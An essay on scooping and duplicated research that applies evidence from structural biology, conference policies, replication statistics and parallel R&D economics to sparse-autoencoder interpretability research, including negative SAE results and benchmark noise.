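Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published, but their papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. A scooped paper therefore got about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the citation gap came from differences in where the papers were published, and between papers in the same journal it was 4%.

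Scientists expected much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine submitting a paper and then being scooped:

| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped before publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% |

The division of credit also depends on how well known each lab is. A well-known lab that beat a little-known one received 65% of the two papers' citations, while a little-known lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the lab it had beaten. Scooped novices also fared worse than scooped veterans in the longer run, with 34% fewer citations to their later work compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

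Most lost credit hurts the losing team rather than science, since readers who cite the winner still have the result. Science loses more if people leave, and scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to be uploading structures five years later.

These percentages probably don't apply directly to machine learning. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper mostly confirms the first. The two SAE papers of autumn 2023 used different language models and tests, which gave readers a reason to cite both. Interpretability teams also share their work earlier. In the survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated a paper before journal publication, and most losing teams learned of their rivals near the end of a project. An interpretability team that sees a rival's preprint can post its own within days or change direction.

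Changing direction also takes time. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their first data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams that lost at the last stage. They used the time to add more structures and study what the protein does, which recovered some of the lost credit.

Duplicate work may be less useful in machine learning than in protein research, where repeating an experiment checks a measurement. A second machine learning paper that proposes the same formula as the first and tests it less thoroughly may add nothing.

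### Conference rules on concurrent work

Structural biologists lost citations largely because top journals preferred the first paper. The main AI conferences try to limit this preference with rules on contemporaneous work, meaning work so recent that reviewers shouldn't hold it against a submission. Besides ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR's reviewer guide, the NeurIPS handbook and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* set out these rules for 2026:

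| Venue | What counts as contemporaneous | What authors must do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Peer-reviewed papers published in the two months before the deadline | Nothing, although ICLR encourages citation |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Papers that went online after 1 March 2026, including preprints | Cite and discuss them, and compare results where feasible |
| ICML 2026 | Work made public less than two months before the deadline, unless the teams share an author | Nothing |
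| ACL Rolling Review | Papers published less than three months before the deadline | Nothing, although reviewers may suggest citing them |

Review policies are most lenient about earlier work that exists only as a preprint. ICLR excuses authors from comparing their work with such papers, whatever their age. ACL Rolling Review treats a missing reference as a real weakness only if the earlier work was formally published. Under ACL's *Reviewer Guidelines*, authors are also not expected to run a time-consuming experimental comparison with work less than three months old.

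Suppose a rival's preprint appears ten weeks before the deadline. Reviewers for ICLR or an ACL conference could not validly reject a submission for leaving it out. At ICML the preprint would count as earlier work. At NeurIPS that would depend on whether it went online after 1 March. ACL Rolling Review planned to revise its author guidelines after the August 2026 reviewing cycle, so the current version is worth checking.

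The rules protect a team from being rejected only because a rival finished shortly before it, but a conference can't control which team readers cite. The rules also don't excuse copying. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as earlier work, even if it came out the week before, and gives submissions that closely resemble recent papers an extra check for plagiarism and missing credit.

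ICLR's exemption for preprints also shifts some of the burden of duplication from the second team to the first. Taggart published *ProLU* as a forum post. Under this rule, a later team could propose the same function without comparing it to ProLU, and reviewers couldn't reject the paper for that. The rule is fair to a team that missed the post, but it gives less protection to people who share ideas early and informally.

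### Rushed work

Fear of being scooped can harm research even when nobody gets scooped. Hill and Stein (2025) start *Race to the Bottom* with a model of a scientist deciding when to publish. Extra time improves the work but gives rivals a better chance of finishing first. The most important projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them.

To test this, they estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts known before work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th, and teams finished them over two months faster. These structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which the archive scores objectively using measures such as how sharp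 the experimental data are and how well the proposed structure fits them.

To test whether quality drops just because important proteins are harder to study, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to map a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. In these groups, the drop in quality for more promising proteins was smaller. They also ran a survey experiment across several fields of science, in which people who thought a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Together, these results are good evidence that competition causes at least part of the drop in quality.

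Racing to avoid coming second led to more duplicate work. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Overestimating the harm of being scooped makes rushing look more sensible than it is. Suppose that another month of checks would bring a paper 10% more citations, and that being scooped would reduce its citations by 21%. The month is then worth taking unless the chance of being scooped during it is above about 43%. A team that believed the loss was 59%, the surveyed biologists' average estimate, would publish immediately if that chance was above about 15%.

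An interpretability team in a hurry can save time by training each SAE only once or by leaving competing methods badly tuned. Repeating the work properly costs much less than repeating a protein experiment, but someone first has to notice the problem, and nobody can tell from a single training run which latents would be missing from a second.

### Crowding

Economists call the loss from too many people working on the same thing the "stepping on toes" effect. Charles Jones included it in a 1995 model of economic growth. Leaving out the part about how existing knowledge affects new research, his equation is

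new ideas per year = c × Lᵃ

where L is the number of researchers, c is a constant and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the ideas. Studies of company research, mostly based on patents, often put the figure near 0.5, and then twice as many researchers produce only √2, or about 1.4, times as many ideas. Such estimates are rough. They pick up other effects besides duplication, for example if the extra researchers are less experienced. Nobody seems to have made one for interpretability.

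The same formula can estimate how much progress is lost when researchers neglect a question. Suppose ten teams work on one question and nobody works on another that is just as promising. With a = 0.5 and c = 1, they produce √10 ≈ 3.2 units of progress. Five teams on each question would produce 2 × √5 ≈ 4.5, about 40% more. The gain is smaller if the popular question is more promising, and researchers often have good reasons to think it is.

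The way science gives credit does little to spread teams across questions. When a fifth team joins four others, total progress rises from 2 to about 2.24, so the newcomer adds 0.24 but receives 0.45 if all five share the credit equally. The 44% of citations that went to scooped papers softens the loss for the losing team, but it also makes a crowded question a fairly safe choice.

SAE research looks crowded in this way. New variants kept appearing in 2026, even though Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from SAEs the year before. In October, *ClasSAE* (2026) introduced a design that aligns latents with classes. In November, Delisle and Tan proposed a training change that any SAE could use.

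The sign-aware SAE shows how small the differences between SAE variants have become. Wieciech and colleagues, who designed it, acknowledge that an earlier design, AbsTopK, already let latents take negative values. They call theirs "the first two-sided, gated, no-shrinkage SAE for signed feature sharing", and each of those adjectives distinguishes it from an earlier method. They also found that separate thresholds for positive and negative values, one of its new features, could be rewritten as a single threshold with a shifted constant.

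Still, with half as many latents, their design reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary Gated SAE and left far fewer latents permanently off. The original reason for the design was that a latent's two sides could have opposite meanings, but people who examined latents without knowing which design they came from rarely found this.

Nobody knows what these teams would have worked on instead, but Delisle and Tan found one question that deserved attention sooner. Many teams judge an SAE by how much of the variation in a model's activations it reproduces. In the middle layers of the models they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of that variation lay along a single direction. If the share is 99%, an SAE that reproduces this direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variation still scores 99.67%.

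Their own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 99.96% but missed 33% of the variation outside the main direction. The problem is much smaller for some published SAEs, whose developers rescaled the activations before training. In 2024, when the Gated, ProLU, TopK and JumpReLU teams were competing over reconstruction accuracy, researchers described the unusually large activations that cause the problem.

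## How much a second independent result confirms

A team that publishes second gets less credit, but its result can still help others judge whether the first one holds. The Matryoshka SAE team called its overlap with other work a "natural replication". How much such a replication confirms depends on how likely the second team was to get the same answer even if the first result were wrong.

### Why an accidental replication can be better

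A team that sets out to replicate a published result knows what number to expect. If it gets a different one, it will probably check its code, try another learning rate and run the experiment again, but if the numbers match, it will probably stop looking for errors. Both habits are sensible, but together they bias the second result towards the first.

When two teams don't know about each other, neither can use the other's result to decide when its own experiment is finished. If their results agree, the most obvious explanation is that they measured the same thing.

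We can put rough numbers on this. Suppose a method is as likely to work as not, and that an experiment gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if the method works and 0.3 if it doesn't. (Noise in SAE benchmarks can easily make a useless change look like an improvement.) After one positive result, the probability that the method works is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%

and after a second, independent one it is

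0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.64 / 0.73 = 88%.

Now suppose that half the time the second experiment merely repeats the first result, because the two share a flaw. After a positive first result, the second is then positive with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the method works, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it doesn't. The probability that the method works becomes

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.65) = 0.72 / 0.915 = 79%.

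The second result now adds 6 percentage points instead of 15. If later results always repeated the first, they would add nothing, however many there were.

In this model, a negative second result, unlike a positive one, counts in full even if the teams share a lot, because it can only occur when the second result isn't repeating the first. It lowers the 73% to 43% in either case.

If two independent teams report success while a third fails and doesn't publish, readers will think the finding is 88% likely to be true when the right figure is 67%. That is lower than the probability after a single success with no hidden failure.

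### What teams can share

Two teams that study the same language model may both be describing a quirk of that model, and a bug in a shared code library will affect everyone who uses it. Shared data can mislead both teams just as badly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published informal notes on detecting harmful requests. They had taken harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another, and noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. A detector could therefore have done well by looking for question marks. They fixed this, but two teams that used the raw datasets could both have reported a question detector as a detector of harmful intent.

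A shared assumption is harder to spot because it may seem too obvious to mention. The two SAE papers of autumn 2023 used different language models and training data, so their agreement is good evidence that SAEs find latents people can interpret. But both teams assumed that a model represents concepts as directions and that only a few are active at once. An SAE describes every activation in that form, whether or not the model works that way, so the agreement is much weaker evidence for the assumption.

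### Three negative results on SAEs

By the start of 2025, researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs but had little evidence that SAEs outperformed simpler tools at any practical task. Three teams then tested this within about three months.

In January 2025, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues) compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model towards them. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE latents, 500 for each layer studied, and a language model wrote examples with and without each concept.

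Detection was scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The simplest method, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, scored 0.942. The SAE latent whose description matched the concept scored 0.695. Using the labelled examples to choose the latent raised this to 0.917, about the same as a classifier that only counts words (0.914).

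For steering, each method pushed the model towards a concept while the model answered ordinary instructions. A second language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Steering method | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
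| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025) tested probes on 113 datasets. Each dataset has a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, while the paper's SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

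The team tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary kinds of probe. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. With SAE probes added to the options, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance was slightly lower than without them, so some of those SAE probes must have done best on the validation data by luck.

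That test used plenty of clean, balanced data, where the team hadn't expected SAEs to help much. The team then cut the training examples to as few as two, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half the labels at random. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in any setting. They also often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

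In a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, two of the researchers described how they reached this conclusion. Their earlier post had been more positive. They wrote that several times an SAE seemed to outperform other methods, but its advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a good baseline.

The Google DeepMind notes followed in March. Smith and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful intent, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. A probe with a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

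The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's copy of each activation. With the original SAEs, this lowered performance by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of data and by 0.048 on new kinds, so the SAEs were discarding some information the probe needed.

### How independent they were

The studies tested different tasks, but they had a lot else in common:

| | Wu and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
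|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 2 9B, with the main tests repeated on Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| SAEs | *Gemma Scope* | *Gemma Scope*, and another team's for Llama | *Gemma Scope*, plus some trained on chat data |
| Link to Google DeepMind's team | Thanked Neel Nanda for advice on choosing latents | Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan were co-authors | The team itself |

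The probing paper also came from a research training programme in which Nanda was the mentor. The probing team and the DeepMind team therefore probably knew of each other's results before publishing, which removes the main advantage of an accidental replication. If the *Gemma Scope* SAEs had some unusual fault, it could have affected all three studies. The Llama experiments reduce this risk somewhat because they used a different model and a different SAE design.

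Bias is a smaller worry than usual because the three groups that agreed didn't all want the same answer. Google DeepMind had built the *Gemma Scope* SAEs and developed two of the leading designs, so its team had good reason to hope they would do well. The probing paper's two lead authors wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Wu's team, however, had a competing method to introduce, which scored 0.543 on steering.

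The probing paper and the DeepMind notes both relied on the assumption that a probe built from a few clean concepts would ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so cope better with unfamiliar data. After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE would beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Harmful intent, for example, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. If a perfect SAE could fail the test, then failing it is weaker evidence against existing SAEs. The steering experiments in *AxBench* didn't depend on this assumption, so its result is the most independent of the three.

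The agreement still led Smith and colleagues to put less priority on SAE research. They called their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", but other teams had found similar failures, including in steering, probing and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They also speculated that the field was over-invested in SAEs, but mentioned an exception, an Anthropic study in which SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse. The team kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data because it had found its own question-mark problem by looking at SAE latents.

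That seems a reasonable response, since three failures on different tasks are good reason to doubt that SAEs will be broadly useful. But each task had been tested only once or twice, so the evidence about any one of them was weaker than the overall agreement suggests.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reran the *AxBench* steering comparison with a new method that uses labelled examples to choose and label SAE latents. SAEs then came close to LoRA, which had scored nearly four times as high in the original study. Wu and colleagues had already suspected that poor descriptions of the latents were partly to blame for the SAEs' low scores. The new result substantially corrects the original comparison, although LoRA itself had scored well below simple prompting, and an SAE that needs labelled examples is less appealing. The new result does not change the probing results.

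### Independent teams with the same weak measure

The negative studies shared some people and equipment, but they measured things that users care about. Some of the positive results of 2024 were more independent but didn't measure those things. Teams at rival companies developed the Gated and TopK SAEs, and both reported that their SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than an ordinary one.

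Their agreement is strong evidence about reconstruction but much weaker evidence that the new SAEs were more useful, which is what most readers wanted to know. Kantamneni and colleagues cite both papers as examples of work that judged SAEs by stand-in measures such as reconstruction error, because nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model. Suppose there is a 50% probability that a new design makes SAEs more useful, and a 0.8 chance that it improves reconstruction whether or not it does. Two independent successes at improving reconstruction, or even a hundred, would leave the probability that it is more useful at 50%.

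A good reconstruction score is some evidence that an SAE works, but it can be very misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the features. Two teams using that score could have agreed that their SAEs worked well when both had missed more than 90% of the true features.

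A second team will therefore usually learn more by using a different measure than by repeating the first team's measure on a new model.

### A journal policy for scooped papers

In January 2018, the journal PLOS Biology adopted a policy of publishing accidental replications. Its staff editors (2018) announced in *The importance of being second* that a scooped team could submit its own paper within six months of the first one's publication or appearance as a preprint. They argued that a finding is more credible when two groups reach it in parallel, and that this "organic" replication is even better than a planned one, which is often expensive.

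An accidental replication is not always "even better" than a planned one. It protects well against copying the first team's answer, but a planned replication can target the weakest part of the first team's experiment. The SAE probing team overturned its own earlier impression by deliberately looking for stronger baselines. A second team that independently made the same mistake would only have reinforced it.

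PLOS Biology's policy requires the second paper to be at least as rigorous as the first, and the journal won't consider preliminary "placeholder" studies (*Journal Information*). PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020 (*making strides in research reporting*, 2021). Under the current rules, reviewers can't count the earlier paper against the second one's novelty, but authors have to cite and discuss it (*Complementary Research*).

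Kim and Corn (2018), in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, describe one of the first uses of the new policy from both sides. Jacob Corn's lab had discovered that some of the guide molecules used in CRISPR gene editing can set off an immune response. The lab finished writing its paper on 21 February 2018. Two days later, Jin-Soo Kim's lab published the same core finding, based on different cells and guide molecules. Corn assumed that his paper would go unpublished, but an editor told him about the policy and his lab submitted the paper on 26 February.

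Corn's lab added a discussion of Kim's paper but ran no new experiments in response, so that the work would remain an "accidental confirmation". Corn could see a case for building on Kim's paper instead. Kim was pleased to have the finding confirmed and expected the second paper to bring more attention to the first.

It is unclear how often authors have used the policy. PLOS's announcement of the wider policy, also titled *The importance of being second*, calls the editors' experience "exemplary" and the scooped papers thorough, but gives no numbers. It also doesn't compare how often the results held up with how often results in other journals did.

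### What machine-learning venues offer

No major machine-learning venue seems to have an equivalent policy. The rules on contemporaneous work at NeurIPS and other conferences protect a second paper for a while, but they don't count its agreement with the first as a contribution.

The closest alternative is probably the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). Under its *Acceptance Criteria*, a paper must support its claims with convincing evidence and be of interest to some of the journal's readers. Neither criterion requires the result to be new, so a scooped team can submit there without a six-month limit.

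Planned replications have a clearer route to publication. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for checking published claims, an official track of the 2026 conference. According to NeurIPS's May 2026 newsletter, papers first had to be accepted by TMLR, and the submission deadline was 30 September. An accidental duplicate might qualify if its authors rewrote it as a test of the first paper, though the track isn't meant for accidental duplicates.

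A second negative result is harder to publish. NeurIPS introduced a "Negative Results" category for 2026 submissions, but its reviewing guidelines require such a result to be surprising and to contradict a popular belief. The first paper to show SAEs performing worse than a simple baseline could have met that standard, but the third would have surprised fewer people. The Google DeepMind team didn't think its notes were a good fit for a paper and published them informally, and researchers in the field still read them. A less well-known team couldn't count on informal notes reaching those readers.

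Copying the PLOS policy directly would also be risky in interpretability. Six months is a reasonable limit in biology because few labs could start and finish a project in that time. An interpretability team can train an SAE in a day, so it could read a new paper, repeat the work and submit it as an independent discovery well before the deadline. A machine-learning version would need evidence of when the second team got its result, such as code or training logs dated before the first paper appeared.

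## When parallel attempts speed up the search for better methods

A second team can be useful even if it doesn't confirm the first team's results, because it may find a better method or find one sooner. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson worked out when this justifies paying for several attempts at once. Much of his reasoning applies to interpretability, but the benefit shrinks quickly when the attempts are alike or when nobody can reliably tell which one is best.

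### Several attempts at once

Nelson had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and his example was a new fighter aircraft. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numbers. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With a single prototype, the expected cost in millions is

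10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90.

If the air force builds prototypes of two different designs, the chance that at least one is good rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. It finishes only the better one, so the expected cost is

2 × 10 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88.

The second prototype more than pays for itself, and it also cuts the expected time from 58 months to about 51. A third prototype costs slightly more than it saves, but it is still worth building if the air force would pay $1 million to have the aircraft a month earlier:

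| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost plus $1 million per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0m | 58.0 months | $148.0m |
| Two at once | $88.0m | 50.8 months | $138.8m |
| Three at once | $90.8m | 46.5 months | $137.3m |
| Four at once | $96.5m | 43.9 months | $140.4m |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4m | 65.7 months | $146.1m |

Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson recommended parallel projects most strongly when the hoped-for advance is large, it is very unclear which approach is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. RAND's summary of the memorandum adds that it may even make sense to develop several systems completely and then choose between them.

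The atomic bomb project is Scherer's most famous example. US officials initially backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but the project cancelled its centrifuge plant less than a year later. If officials had chosen only one method early on, they could easily have chosen the wrong one.

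SAE research can meet Nelson's condition about cheap prototypes. A small SAE takes about a day to train, while a public suite such as *Gemma Scope* takes years of chip time. Before releasing that suite in 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers compared Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, then used JumpReLU for the suite. Training three sets of trial SAEs took little compute compared with what a poor choice could have wasted across more than 400 final SAEs.

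Two features of the aircraft example are often missing in interpretability research. The air force stops work on the losing prototype, but nobody stops separate research teams, which usually carry on until each has a paper. The prototypes also have different designs. If they had the same design, they would succeed or fail together, and the second would add $10 million to the cost without saving any time. A simultaneous duplicate is close to that case, because although it protects against one team making a mistake or giving up, it explores very little that the other team isn't already exploring.

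### One attempt after another

Scherer points out that Nelson omitted the option in the last row of the table, in which the air force builds one prototype and starts another only if the first is poor. This is the cheapest plan in the table and the slowest. It is better than building two prototypes at once if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000.

Working in sequence also lets researchers learn from each attempt before starting the next, an advantage these numbers don't include. Matryoshka SAEs depended on this. David Chanin's team found feature absorption by studying existing SAEs, and the two Matryoshka teams then designed a loss to reduce it. Running ten more projects in early 2024 would have been a poor substitute, because no one had yet described feature absorption.

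Scherer notes that projects running at the same time can also learn from each other, which strengthens the case for parallel work. The case is also stronger when more than one success would be useful. Both conditions hold to some extent in interpretability, since teams share early results in forum posts and different users want different things from an SAE.

The best plan often combines parallel and sequential attempts. In one of Scherer's calculations, each project has a 5% chance of success and a funder wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds within six periods. The cheapest schedule is to run 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that follow, stopping as soon as one succeeds. Starting small saves money because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary.

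Another calculation suggests that two rounds are enough to get most of the savings. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials have to run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives a 66% chance of success. With two yearly rounds, it pays to plan for up to 174 trials, which raises the chance of success to 83% and the expected wait from 1 year to 1.4. Even though the calculation assumes that nobody learns from failed trials, the second round raises profit substantially. A third or fourth round adds hardly any more.

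Interpretability teams usually wait weeks rather than years between rounds, so trying methods one after another delays them less than it delayed the air force. However, separate teams don't share a budget. A team that waits for the others' results saves the field computing time but risks being scooped.

### How much better the best attempt is

Nelson's prototypes are either good or poor, while interpretability methods come in many grades. If users can adopt the best one, what matters is how far it exceeds the average. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the usual measure of spread. The expected lead of the best of n independent attempts is then:

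| Attempts | Lead over the average attempt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 4 | 1.03σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

The second attempt adds 0.56σ to the expected best score, and the fourth adds only 0.18σ. If σ were 5 points on a benchmark, those gains would be 2.8 points and a little under 1 point.

Real attempts gain less than this because they resemble one another and because tests are noisy. Let ρ be the correlation between the qualities of any two attempts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always equally good. Let τ be the standard deviation of the errors in measuring quality. If people adopt whichever attempt has the highest measured score, the expected gain is

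gain = cₙ × σ²(1 − ρ) / √(σ²(1 − ρ) + τ²)

where cₙ is the constant from the table, such as 1.03 for four attempts.

To see where this comes from, split the quality of each attempt into a part that all the attempts share and a part of its own. If the shared idea is bad, every attempt suffers equally, and choosing between them can't help. Only the other part, which has variance σ²(1 − ρ), gives anyone something to choose between. Measurement errors add τ² to the variance of the scores, so the top score leads the average by cₙ × √(σ²(1 − ρ) + τ²). Some of that lead is luck. The share that is real is

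σ²(1 − ρ) / (σ²(1 − ρ) + τ²)

and multiplying the lead by this share gives the formula.

With four attempts and σ = 1, the gain is 1.03 if the attempts are independent and the test is perfect. If the attempts have a correlation of 0.75, only a quarter of the variance is between them, which halves the spread and reduces the gain to 0.51. Adding measurement error of τ = 1 reduces the gain further, to 1.03 × 0.25/√1.25 = 0.23. The winner's measured lead over the average attempt is then 1.15 on average, but four-fifths of that lead is due to measurement error.

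The formula can also be used to compare ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute. A team might have enough for 16 training runs, with σ = 1, τ = 1 and ρ = 0.75 as before. Averaging two runs of the same variant halves the error variance, and averaging four cuts it to a quarter.

| Use of the 16 runs | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 16 variants, one run each | 0.39 |
| 8 variants, two runs each | 0.41 |
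| 4 variants, four runs each | 0.36 |
| 4 less similar variants (ρ = 0.25), four runs each | 0.77 |

The first three rows hardly differ, but making the variants less similar roughly doubles the gain. Four such variants with only one run each would give 0.58. These figures leave out the work of thinking up variants, and a different idea usually takes more thought than another adjustment to an old one.

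A bell curve may also understate the value of extra attempts. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned 48% to 93% of total profits in the samples studied. To imitate this, Scherer simulated dart throws at boards of 100 squares, each with a hidden payoff. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the best square on each board averaged about $335,000. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, it paid to make at least 100 throws, even though about 36 of the first 100 earned nothing because they hit a square that an earlier throw had hit.

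A fair amount of duplication can therefore be worthwhile when a few successes matter far more than the rest. But Scherer's darts landed at random, and he warns that the benefit falls if the throwers all aim for the same area. Teams that have read the same posts and know the same list of faults probably do so quite often.

### What seven SAE designs added

The SAE designs of 2024 give some idea of how this works. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared seven designs on eight measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs with the same code library, on Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

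Most of these designs were attempts to improve reconstruction without using more latents, and many succeeded. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and the original ReLU design. Between 100 and 500, all but P-annealing and ReLU were about equally good, so a user working in that range would have gained little from having the other five to choose from.

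These rankings often did not hold on other measures. Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better than P-annealing SAEs but consistently had more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs came fifth on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values. They were also the only design that generally got better at separating concepts as the SAEs grew. They beat the other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and on removing unwanted associations.

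Matryoshka SAEs seem to stand out mainly because they addressed a different fault, while the other teams were mostly pursuing the same goal, which means a high ρ in the formula. Their nested loss is also distinctive, but a new loss isn't enough on its own. P-annealing changes the loss too, by gradually moving the L1 penalty closer to a count of active latents, and it didn't stand out.

Some caution is needed because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both *SAEBench* and the joint Matryoshka paper, although the evaluation code and the SAEs are public. The Matryoshka design was also often no better than others at an L0 above 200, and its advantage on the measure of unwanted associations disappeared with Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this smaller model may not represent the tested concepts well enough for the measure to work.

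It is also hard to say how much the competition of 2024 sped up the search. Bart Bussmann's team built its Matryoshka SAE on BatchTopK, which grew out of TopK, so earlier designs contributed to the one that stood out. But a single team working through the same designs in turn might also have reached the Matryoshka design, more slowly and with less computing.

### Choosing a winner with noisy tests

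Parallel attempts only help if somebody can pick the best one. In May 2026 Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, tested whether its measures were good enough for that. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first ran the same tests five times on one SAE from *Gemma Scope*, changing only the random seed of the test. Any difference between the five scores had to be noise. From the results, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real:

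| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text with 5 latents, over 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier that relies on a false shortcut, such as judging people's professions by their gender. They then switch off the latents for gender and measure how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the latents for one category, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the others. On the version with 50 latents, researchers can't tell two SAEs apart from a single run of each unless one scores almost twice as high as the other.

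The training seed also adds noise. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, a detail that a researcher might tune. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of variant and how much came from the seed or from when in training the test took place.

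Only seven scores showed a difference between the variants that was clearly not due to chance. Another 12 gave weak evidence of a difference and 15 gave none. Of the seven, four were basic measures of reconstruction and of how many latents ever turn on, and two came from the 113-dataset classification test. The last tested whether changing some latents could alter one fact about a thing, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

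On nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different for each of the three seeds. That is fewer than the 38%, or about 13 scores, expected if every winner were random, and Chanin treats the nine as an illustration rather than as separate evidence. Still, on those nine scores, someone who trained each variant once could have reported any of three variants as the best.

The luck factor in the formula can be large. In these results, the choice of variant accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores on the standard versions of spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. A researcher who picked the top scorer from single runs should therefore expect only about a tenth of its lead to be real. The exact share is uncertain because it was estimated from three seeds.

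Running more seeds can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Scores on both of these tests sometimes fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. When Chanin also ran the tests on artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. Even the most trustworthy scores can rank variants differently. With every seed, the variant with one nested size per step had better reconstruction scores, while the variant with two did better on the classification test with five latents.

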